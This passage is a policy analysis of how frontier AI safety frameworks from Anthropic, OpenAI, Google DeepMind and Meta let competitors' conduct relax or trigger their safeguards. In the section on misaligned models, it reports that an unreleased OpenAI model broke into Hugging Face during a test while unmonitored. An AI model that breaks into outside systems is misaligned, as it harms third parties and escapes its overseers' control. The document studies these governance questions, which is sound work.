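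A commercial rival that skimped on testing would not seem to qualify. The justification was also narrow. Anthropic would loosen its rules because a more capable AI could help stop the threat. It did not claim that its restraint would be pointless if others were careless.

This gave rivals a good deal of assurance, but it left Anthropic exposed. Except in an emergency, Anthropic was in nearly the same position as the developer with no exit in the payoff example, which needs a lot of confidence in its rival. A sceptical rival could reasonably ask whether Anthropic would keep a promise so damaging to itself once others had pulled ahead.

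### The Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. In May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. They promised to stop if they could not keep risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for what rivals do.

That looks stricter than METR's proposal, but each company sets its own thresholds. It can therefore make a threshold, or its definition of acceptable risk, depend on its competitors and still claim to have kept the promise. An outsider would find that claim hard to dispute. When Stelling and colleagues reviewed the twelve frameworks that followed the summit, every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

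The companies signed together, which at least showed each of them that the others had made the same promise. But none of them promised to pause if another found a dangerous capability, as they would have under Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

### The footnote of October 2024

Five months after the Seoul summit, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 2.0, which it described as helping to satisfy the Seoul commitments. The new version retained the main promise. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would use temporary measures that gave the same level of protection. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until it had the required security.

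Anthropic removed the emergency exception, the footnote about a race to the bottom, and the promise to plan its finances for a pause. It added the footnote already mentioned, under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them and the rival's actions posed a serious risk for the world. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in making a case to the American government for regulation that would reduce the risk to acceptable levels.

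Anthropic kept the clause word for word in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025). But version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for automating AI research into two. A rival could then trigger the clause by crossing any of four thresholds, up from two.

The two exceptions differ in almost every detail:

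| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state | Any other actor at the frontier |
| How bad things must be | Global catastrophe likely to be imminent | A serious risk for the world |
| Reason for relaxing | AI would help in the defence | Anthropic would add little to the risk |
| Role of governments | Anthropic consults them before it acts | Anthropic urges the American government to regulate |
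| What Anthropic tells the public | Its case for acting, as far as possible | The overall level of risk, including its own |

Rivals may also have entered version 2.0 in a less obvious way. As one condition for releasing a dangerous model, Anthropic had to have people try to misuse it and show that attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". Anthropic did not define these tools there, although for its threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons it fixed the baseline at what people could find online in 2023. If "other available tools" includes rivals' current models, a careless rival would make the test easier to pass, and Anthropic would not need to use the footnote or acknowledge anything.

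### How the clauses do on the four tests

Anthropic's promise to pause binds it when its rivals are careful, because neither of its two exceptions applies unless another actor is careless. METR's clause also leaves a developer bound when its rivals are careful, provided that the rest of the developer's policy is strong.

Outsiders could check the trigger in version 1.0 to some extent, because Anthropic had to consult governments, which might know things about a rogue state that a company does not, and because a global emergency is hard to invent. The trigger in version 2.0 was much harder to check. Anthropic had to judge how capable a rival's model was, whether the rival's safeguards were equivalent to its own, and whether the result was a serious risk for the world. It did not say what evidence it would need, and if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement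 of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer.

The words "on track to imminently pass" make this worse, because they allow Anthropic to act on a forecast. Its stated reason, that the added risk "would be small", is plausible only after a rival has released its model. Suppose, with the same invented numbers as before (a 1% yearly chance of an attack with weak safeguards and 0.1% with strong ones), that a rival is six months from releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If another developer already has a dangerous model and weakens its safeguards now, the chance of an attack over those six months rises from about 0.05% to about 0.5%, entirely because of that developer's decision. Once the rival has released its model, the same weak safeguards would add only about a tenth as much in each six months.

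None of the three does well at limiting how far a developer may relax its safeguards or providing for their return. Version 1.0 set no minimum level of safeguards, although its emergency exception should presumably end with the emergency. In version 2.0, Anthropic did not promise to stay more careful than the rival, to limit the change to the kind of danger the rival had created, or to restore its safeguards if the rival improved. METR at least wanted the developer to keep working for limits that would bind all developers, itself included.

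Rivals could in principle know about the clause in advance, because every version of Anthropic's policy was public. They would probably also learn if Anthropic had lowered its safeguards, since the new footnote was attached to the rule on policy changes, and Anthropic had promised to update the public text before any change took effect. But the clause was easy to miss, because Anthropic mentioned neither the new footnote nor the removal of the passages it replaced when it listed the most notable changes of version 2.0 in a changelog. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification, and they warned that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation.

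Even Anthropic seems to have overlooked the footnote. In 2026 it described its previous policy as a commitment to reduce its own models' risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description fits version 1.0 quite well, but the policy had contained the relaxation clause for sixteen months by then.

There is still a reasonable case for the footnote. It gave Anthropic the kind of exit that made holding back easier in the payoff example, and version 1.0 had no such exit for ordinary commercial rivals. An exit that a company has announced is also better than one it improvises under pressure. But a company that judges a competitor's safeguards privately could easily use the exit by mistake.

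### Where the clauses came from

Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals (later METR) were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It also mentioned policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. In version 2.0 it credited METR again and linked to METR's September 2023 proposal. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with the proposal's framing and language, has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.

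Anthropic's 2024 footnote closely resembles METR's clause. Both let a developer relax its commitments because others are careless, but require it to be open about the danger from AI systems, including its own, and to press the government to act. METR's clause probably had some influence on the footnote, since Anthropic linked to the page that contains the clause, but Anthropic did not say where the footnote came from.

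If Anthropic did borrow the idea, it softened the conditions. METR wanted a developer to do all the advocacy it could before using the clause, but Anthropic promised to start investing in advocacy after using it. METR also wanted the developer to declare its own scaling unsafe. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk while arguing that its own share of any increase was small.

The evidence for a link to the earlier analyses of AI races is much weaker. METR's proposal does not cite Armstrong and colleagues, Askell and colleagues or Brundage and colleagues, and Anthropic did not mention them in its acknowledgements for either version. Amanda Askell, who led the 2019 paper on cooperation, and Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, both later moved to Anthropic. They could have brought these ideas with them, but their moves don't show that they did. METR's worry about careful developers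 falling behind resembles what Askell and colleagues described, and the phrase "race to the bottom" also fits their argument. But the phrase is common in writing about regulation and trade, and anyone thinking about a competitive industry might have the same worry.

The reasons that METR and Anthropic gave for their clauses also differ from those in the race literature. METR wanted to avoid a world in which only the careful slow down, and Anthropic argued in 2024 that its own contribution to the risk would be small. Neither claimed that such a clause would make rivals more careful. Anthropic did hope to influence rivals, but by example. It wanted its approach to be "exportable", so that other companies would see that safety and innovation were compatible and adopt similar policies. Rivals might follow that example, but they could not learn from it what Anthropic would do if they did not.

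The passage closest to the race analyses is the 2023 footnote in which Anthropic refused to use its rivals' models as a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues had modelled teams that cut their precautions in response to one another, and Anthropic was trying to avoid doing the same. It dropped the footnote in the revision that introduced the relaxation clause.

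## How do the clauses that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others published by 2025 compare?

In February 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta followed Anthropic in including clauses about competitors in their frameworks. OpenAI did the same in April. Of these three clauses, only OpenAI's has conditions.

### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had no clause about competitors. It covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that act on their own. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical on each risk, with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

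OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical case. Its staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that the next model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the next model until safeguards bring the risk down to high. The example does not mention what other developers are doing.

OpenAI also measured danger against baselines other than rival AI models, and under rules like these a careless rival could not make OpenAI's own model look safer. In the weapons category, a model was low-risk if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. One of OpenAI's sample tests compared biologists who had only a search engine with biologists who also had GPT. In cybersecurity, OpenAI discounted skill at finding the weaker kinds of vulnerability, because attackers could already buy those cheaply.

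OpenAI probably knew of the idea of a relaxation clause, since it credited other organisations with publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to METR's proposal of September 2023, which suggested one. Its reasons for revising the framework in 2025 help explain why it added a clause then. OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would. It also mentioned the growing number of developers with frontier models. Safeguards were about to become a real burden, and OpenAI had more rivals that might not adopt them.

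But rivals could not treat the 2023 rules as fixed. OpenAI called the beta a living document, and its leadership could adopt changes that staff proposed, with evidence for and against them, unless the board objected. OpenAI kept a similar power in 2025, so it can still respond to a careless rival by rewriting its requirements, without meeting the conditions it attached to the relaxation clause. Anthropic can also rewrite its policy. These powers limit how much the conditions in any of these documents can reassure a rival.

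### What OpenAI added in April 2025

OpenAI put the relaxation clause in a short section of the new framework called "Marginal risk" and summarised it in the announcement. The two versions differ in several ways:

- In the announcement, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system. In the framework, it is enough for another developer to "develop or release" a system at the High or Critical level.
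- In the framework, OpenAI can lower only the safeguards it requires "in that capability area". A rival's poorly protected hacking model would not excuse weaker protection against biological weapons.
- OpenAI promises in the framework to share information that supports its claim to be more careful than the rival. It does not specify who would receive it.
- OpenAI explains in the framework that it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Anthropic had used nearly the same phrase in 2023 as a reason for leaving rivals' models out of its baseline.

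Unlike Anthropic in 2024, OpenAI listed the change in its change log, but described it as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and reinforce responsible practices across the industry. A reader of the change log alone would not learn that OpenAI might lower its safeguards.

If OpenAI wanted to use the clause, the process would presumably go like this:

1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has a model at the High or Critical level and has not put comparable safeguards in place.
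2. It assesses whether lowering its own safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse it.
4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment, keeps its safeguards above the rival's, and shares information to show that it has done so.

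The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, for a year at a time. So the people who would judge whether a competitor has been careless are employees of the company that would benefit from that judgement, and they depend on its leadership for their places in the group.

OpenAI's trigger is stricter than Anthropic's because OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's action "has occurred", whereas Anthropic's footnote also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. This is easier to confirm if the rival has published its model's weights, since OpenAI can then download the model and test it, but OpenAI has almost nothing to test if the rival uses the model only internally. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was making major safety decisions "without knowing" whether other labs had comparable standards. A developer without that knowledge could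 rarely meet its own condition, which at least makes casual use of the clause less likely.

### How far OpenAI could relax

OpenAI must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no figure for a meaningful increase. In the earlier example, a developer with a careless rival raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1.01% to 1.1% by weakening its own safeguards. If the attack would kill 5,000 people, the difference is 4.5 extra deaths a year on average. Some people would call that negligible next to the danger the rival has already created, and others would call it serious. OpenAI's chief executive would have to decide whether such an increase is meaningful.

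OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, so it cannot simply copy the rival's safeguards, but this sets no fixed minimum. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can keep its promise with only slightly more. The limit on overall risk also weakens in that case, because OpenAI's model adds less danger when attackers already have an unprotected one. Both limits are therefore loosest when the rival is most careless. OpenAI could defend this as proportionate, since it says only that it could adjust its safeguards "accordingly", but the worst-behaved developer would then have the most influence on how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards.

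Safeguards also can't be compared on a single scale. One developer may be better at refusing dangerous requests and another at preventing theft. If both had a clause like OpenAI's, each could sincerely believe the other was more careless, relax its own safeguards, and still describe itself as more protective.

OpenAI did not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improved its own. It could do so when it reviews the framework, which it does at least once a year, or when it assesses safeguards afresh for releases that its earlier reports do not cover.

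### Where a rival's carelessness matters less

The reasoning behind the clause works better for malicious users than for misaligned models, meaning models that act against the intentions of the people in charge of them. OpenAI has separate safeguards against each. An attacker who already has a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one, but a misaligned model adds a danger of its own even if another company has one too.

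Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a badly supervised model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe by itself, and a well supervised one has a 0.1% chance. The rival supervises its model badly. If the other developer supervises its own model well, the total chance is about 1.1%. If it also supervises badly, the total is about 2%. Relaxing nearly doubles the risk, whereas in the misuse example it added less than a tenth.

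OpenAI's clause covers both kinds of safeguard. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment before it uses a High model on a large scale inside the company. In principle, it could lower that protection because a rival's hacking model was poorly guarded, but only if it first concluded that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It could not reach that conclusion with numbers like these.

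OpenAI has already had an incident of this kind. In 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing power they use by about 20%. A rival that skips such monitoring could do the same training with less computing power, so there is some commercial pressure to drop it. But OpenAI's monitoring protects people from OpenAI's models whatever the rival does.

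### Taking rivals into account without the clause

OpenAI can also let rivals influence its decisions without using the clause. None of the clause's conditions apply when its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other developers' models. The group can rely on "any public evidence" of a rival's safeguards instead of rigorous confirmation, and OpenAI does not have to stay more protective than the rival or announce any adjustment.

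For example, the group might accept lighter monitoring of biology questions because three other companies have equally capable models on the market. OpenAI would still require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it would have changed its view of what is sufficient. It promises to publish its reasoning when it releases a major model, so an outsider might learn that other models had influenced the decision. But it may summarise or redact that reasoning to protect its intellectual property or for safety.

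OpenAI does exclude rivals' models when it decides whether its own model has reached a threshold, though they may affect what it does after that. Its test for whether a danger is "net new" leaves out frontier AI, and it compares models that speed up AI research with what its own researchers could do in 2024.

### Is OpenAI's clause still in force?

According to Constantin, OpenAI said when it announced the rewrite in August 2026 that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The relaxation clause was added after December 2023. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's post on the designation, linked to the company's April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework.

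Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk a system poses. It is not clear whether this framework will replace the Preparedness Framework or what will happen to the clause. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by the end of November 2026.

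The 2025 text leaves unclear whether OpenAI could have used the clause to end its own halt in development if a rival had built a Critical model and carried on. Astra makes this gap more important, and rivals would probably want to know about this case most. The clause covers rivals' models at the Critical level as well as High, and OpenAI would compare a rival's safeguards with "the ones we have committed to". But at the Critical level, the text committed OpenAI only to halting development until it had chosen its safeguards.

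OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to comply with Californian and European rules, has no competitor-dependent clause. If the remaining risk from a model is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards, whatever its rivals have done. OpenAI names this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the Californian law. So if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it could not justify that to a Californian regulator simply by citing the clause in the Preparedness Framework.

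This protection is modest because OpenAI itself judges what level of risk is acceptable. It can also revise the document, although it has promised to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

### Google DeepMind's sentence

In the second version of its framework, in February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on the rest of the field. It removed the sentence in the third version, in September. The sentence was much broader than OpenAI's clause, which lets OpenAI lower the safeguards in one area of capability.

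Other developers could have read it as a warning that Google DeepMind would drop its protocols if others did not adopt any, or as a statement that Google DeepMind would start once enough others had. The second reading is worse for cooperation, because if two developers each wait for the other to start, neither will, even if each would like both to start. A relaxation clause avoids this problem, since the developer keeps its safeguards until a rival does something careless.

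Google DeepMind kept its argument about collective action when it removed the sentence, but it no longer concluded that it might not use the safeguards itself. As written, its framework became a firmer commitment, even though the company had not become more optimistic about its rivals.

### Meta's threshold

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 defines danger relative to competitors. It starts from a set of scenarios that could lead to catastrophe. Its most serious threshold applies if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of them. If Meta cannot reduce that risk, it will stop developing the model.

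Meta's threshold resembles OpenAI's requirement that a danger be "net new", and OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. But OpenAI leaves frontier AI out of the comparison, whereas Meta's word "uniquely" most naturally means that its model does not reach the threshold if another company's model already makes the same scenario possible.

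On that reading, only the first developer to reach a dangerous capability has to stop, which gives a company a reason to let another company reach it first.

The uniqueness condition in Meta's threshold also does not distinguish careful rivals from careless ones. For example, a developer might have a model that could help people make a biological weapon and let only a few vetted laboratories use it, while Meta builds a model with the same ability and plans to release it to everyone. Meta's model would not be unique, in the sense that another model can do the same thing, but it would be the only one an attacker could get. A sensible reading would count Meta's model as dangerous, and Meta may well read its threshold that way, but the wording leaves the choice to Meta.

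### The other developers

The remaining frameworks on METR's list are those of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on each of their criteria, giving 780 scores, and supported each score with quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria fall into four groups: how a developer identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs itself. Cohere had the lowest total, 8%.

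They also calculated that a developer would score 54%, three times the actual median, if it adopted the best practice any of the twelve had on each criterion. Its score would be lowest in risk analysis, at only 39%. This is one of four groups of criteria and includes risk tolerance, the maximum risk a developer is prepared to accept.

Stelling and colleagues wanted developers to state their risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, because a fixed figure shows when standards weaken. Without one, outsiders can only infer what a developer considers acceptable from the safeguards it chooses. If the developer uses a competitor-dependent clause to change those safeguards because a rival was careless, outsiders cannot tell whether it is accepting more risk than before or has found that the old safeguards were unnecessary.

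Several developers measure risk relative to competitors. The researchers treated this as one kind of discretion alongside others, such as promising to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. They accepted that discretion may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain, but thought it limits what outsiders can assess before a danger appears.

They also found little independent oversight of these judgements. The median score for having a senior executive whose job is to manage risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. This lack of oversight matters particularly when a company has to decide whether a competitor has been careless, because the company has an obvious commercial interest in the answer.

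The researchers acknowledge that two reviewers might score the same passage differently, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A developer could therefore presumably earn points for a safeguard even if another clause allowed it to drop that safeguard.

### The clauses side by side

| Developer | Date | Kind of clause | Trigger | Who decides | Duty to disclose | Limit on relaxation |
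|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Relaxation clause | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | The board, after the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose it | The overall level of risk, including its own | None |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | None | | | | |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Relaxation clause | OpenAI confirms that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, and the board can reverse it | The adjustment, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective | Same capability area, no meaningful rise in overall risk, more protective than the rival |
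| OpenAI | April 2025 | Rivals as a factor in judging safeguards | A rival's model has crossed the same threshold | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Its general reasoning for major releases | None |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, removed in September | Adoption of the framework depends on the field | Not specified | Not specified | None | None |
| Meta | February 2025 | Uniqueness threshold | Another model already enables the same scenario | Not specified in the threshold | None | None |

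Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that helps beginners make a known biological weapon, with no safeguards. OpenAI can test the model, announce that it is adjusting its safeguards against biological misuse, and partly lower them. Anthropic, under its 2024 footnote, can lower its safeguards as far as it likes, but it has to acknowledge the overall risk and start lobbying the US government. Google DeepMind could have cited the release as a reason not to follow its protocols, although its clause had no specific trigger. If Meta builds a similar model, it can say the model is below its most serious threshold.

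If the rival protects its model well, Anthropic and OpenAI have to keep their safeguards in full, though OpenAI judges what is sufficient. Google DeepMind could no longer justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the rival's. Whether Meta could go ahead would depend on how it reads "uniquely".

The four tests give these results:

| Clause | Binds the developer when rivals are careful | Outsiders can check the trigger | Limits and reverses relaxation | Rivals know about it in advance |
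|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | Hardly | No | Public, but easy to miss |
| OpenAI's relaxation clause | Yes | Partly | Limits it, but does not reverse it | Yes |
| OpenAI's baseline factor | Partly | Hardly | No | The rule is public, but its effect is hard to see |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Unclear | No | No | The sentence was public, but not what it would lead to |
| Meta, 2025 | Unclear | Partly | No | The threshold is public, but its effect is hard to see |

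OpenAI's relaxation clause does best, mainly because it is the only one that limits how far the developer may relax its requirements. Outsiders could check part of the trigger, since anyone can test a model that a rival has published, and OpenAI would have to share some evidence about the comparison. The clause is rated only "partly" because outsiders could not easily check OpenAI's assessment of the overall risk.

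The baseline factor in the same document does much worse. When OpenAI could use either the clause or the factor, the factor is easier to use because it requires neither an announcement nor rigorous confirmation. A strict clause gives rivals less assurance if the developer can reach much the same result without meeting the clause's conditions.

Meta gets "partly" on checking because outsiders can often find out whether another model has the same capability, but not easily whether Meta relied on that fact. Google DeepMind's sentence fails mostly because it was vague. Removing it probably did more for rivals' confidence than any better wording would have, because it left the company with one fewer reason to abandon its protocols.

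Under these clauses, a careless rival may lead a developer to do less, but none of the 2024 and 2025 clauses obliges a developer to do more when a rival is more careful. Developers did sometimes adopt each other's stricter practices voluntarily. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's updated policy, the one to which Anthropic had added its footnote.

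## Why did Anthropic make its pause commitment depend on rivals in 2026?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and promised to match its rivals' safeguards if all of them had strong ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which made these changes, requires the company to delay a model in only two situations, and both depend on what other developers are doing.

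### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic took out the pledge at the start of its policy not to build dangerous models without adequate safeguards, along with several things that had given it substance:

- Safeguards for models further off. Anthropic used to specify them for two levels beyond its current models, and now does so only for the next level, as Williams and Freund point out. It had found long lists of required controls too rigid. For future models it would rather have developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
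- Protection against theft by states. This became a recommendation for the whole industry.
- The threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. At that point Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.
- The relaxation clause of October 2024, which had little left to relax.

Anthropic gave up its promise to have stronger safeguards ready before its models became more dangerous. It kept the safeguards it already had and promised to maintain or improve them whatever anyone else did. These safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 protections, had been in place since May 2025 and include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls and security measures.

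Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document in place of the pledge. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals, such as becoming better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic grades its progress in public but calls the goals nonbinding. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

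### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic's stated reason in the policy is a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on many developers, so if one paused while the others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research.

In a 2024 footnote, Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the risk if a rival was already careless. By 2026 it was arguing instead that its absence from the frontier would do harm. This newer argument could justify going ahead even when Anthropic's models add a good deal of risk, as long as Anthropic believes the benefit of staying in the race is greater.

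Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It dropped the promise because of this forecast, not because a rival had been reckless, in which case it could have used the footnote. As a result, even a rival that had been careful throughout lost the benefit of the promise.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

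- It is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But it cannot show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also tend to be available by the time such a study ends.
- Governments have moved slowly, and in the United States the emphasis has shifted to competitiveness and growth.
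- One company may not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security against theft "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

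Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that his main complaint about the old rules was that they distorted Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Anthropic would then have had to protect the models against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. This created enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed the thresholds. Karnofsky felt that pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

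That is a good argument against a rule under which a company judges its own models and loses heavily if it answers honestly. The argument would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors, although it loses more by pausing when it has them.

Karnofsky also disagrees with part of the official reason. He doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he says today's situation doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties who both lose by failing to cooperate. He thinks some companies just behind the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too, so he probably means that these companies would not want a joint pause either. If he is right, no evidence about Anthropic's conduct could persuade them to slow down, and a competitor clause could at most influence other companies.

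### Company plans and industry recommendations

For each danger, Anthropic now lists the safeguards it expects to adopt regardless of its rivals and, separately, those it thinks every frontier developer would have to adopt to keep the risk low.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
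| A model helps a well-funded team make new ones | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for expert teams, probably with security that can resist state-level thieves |
| A model that people rely on heavily could commit sabotage | Report on the model's abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that sabotage will not make a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
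| A model automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Research new kinds of security, log all critical development work, test models for bad behaviour, publish reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage. It makes no statement that definite about new weapons and automated research. The two lists therefore differ most in these two areas, where the danger is greatest.

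Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry list on its own. It hopes to get other developers to follow it too through example, technical work and lobbying, and would ultimately like third parties to decide whether each developer's arguments are good enough. The recommended level of security also depends partly on competitors, because developers under a credible common regime would not have to guard against theft by one another and so would need less protection than they do now.

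Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's baseline. The company used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic has to act

The commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy. The two that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

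| Situation | Evidence needed | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence about the competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it still believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
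| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's duty to delay a model begins only when it has clear evidence that it is ahead, but ends as soon as it no longer believes that its lead is significant. Suppose it delays a model because it has good evidence that everyone else is a year behind, and two months later it hears a rumour that a rival has made a breakthrough. If it believes the rumour, it can end the delay, even though a rumour would not have been enough evidence to start one. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant".

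When all its competitors are careful, Anthropic compares its overall risk reduction with theirs, as best it can judge, so it could presumably make up for weaker security with better monitoring. If even one competitor lacks strong safeguards, Anthropic has no duty to match the others.

The commitment to adopt a competitor's better safeguard is the easiest to trigger, because it applies to models at any level of capability. The safeguard can be expensive, as long as it would cost Anthropic about what it costs the competitor. For example, suppose a competitor adopts monitoring that makes its largest training runs a tenth more expensive. If Anthropic had strong evidence that this monitoring was significantly better than its own, and could add it at a similar cost, it would have to make a real effort to do so. Williams and Freund think the commitment is a valuable addition and want other companies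 to copy it.

### A close rival with weak safeguards

Anthropic has no duty to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, or if it cannot tell how good the rival's safeguards are. One of the two commitments that can require a delay applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the other only when all its competitors are careful.

Anthropic also has no duty to delay a model that is dangerous in some other way but not highly capable. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but could not speed up AI research much, Anthropic would have to apply its existing protections more widely and could then release it. This is true even if Anthropic is far ahead and its rivals are all careful.

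Developers most need assurance in a close race, because slowing down much is risky for any of them unless it knows what the others will do. Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors, and one of them is deciding whether to spend several months on stronger safeguards. This competitor thinks there is an 80% chance that each of the other two will be careful, and a 70% chance that Anthropic will get strong evidence of any one company's care. If these chances are independent, the probability that Anthropic will have strong evidence about all three, and so have to match the competitor, is 0.8² × 0.7³, or about 22%. Even if Anthropic could see everyone's safeguards perfectly, the probability would be only 64%. In the earlier payoff example, holding back was worthwhile at a probability above two thirds, or above one third for a developer that could change its mind when the rival raced.

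These numbers are invented, and Anthropic may well be careful even when it has no duty to be. But the competitor would have to rely on its opinion of Anthropic, and the clause would add little to that opinion.

Two developers with the same appendix could also get stuck waiting for evidence of each other's safeguards, much as they could have under Google DeepMind's sentence of February 2025. Anthropic partly addresses this by saying it intends to show its safety work in a form others can check. Karnofsky adds that if Anthropic found strong assurance against catastrophic harm from misaligned models, he would expect it to say so publicly and offer any confidential evidence to the relevant parties in private.

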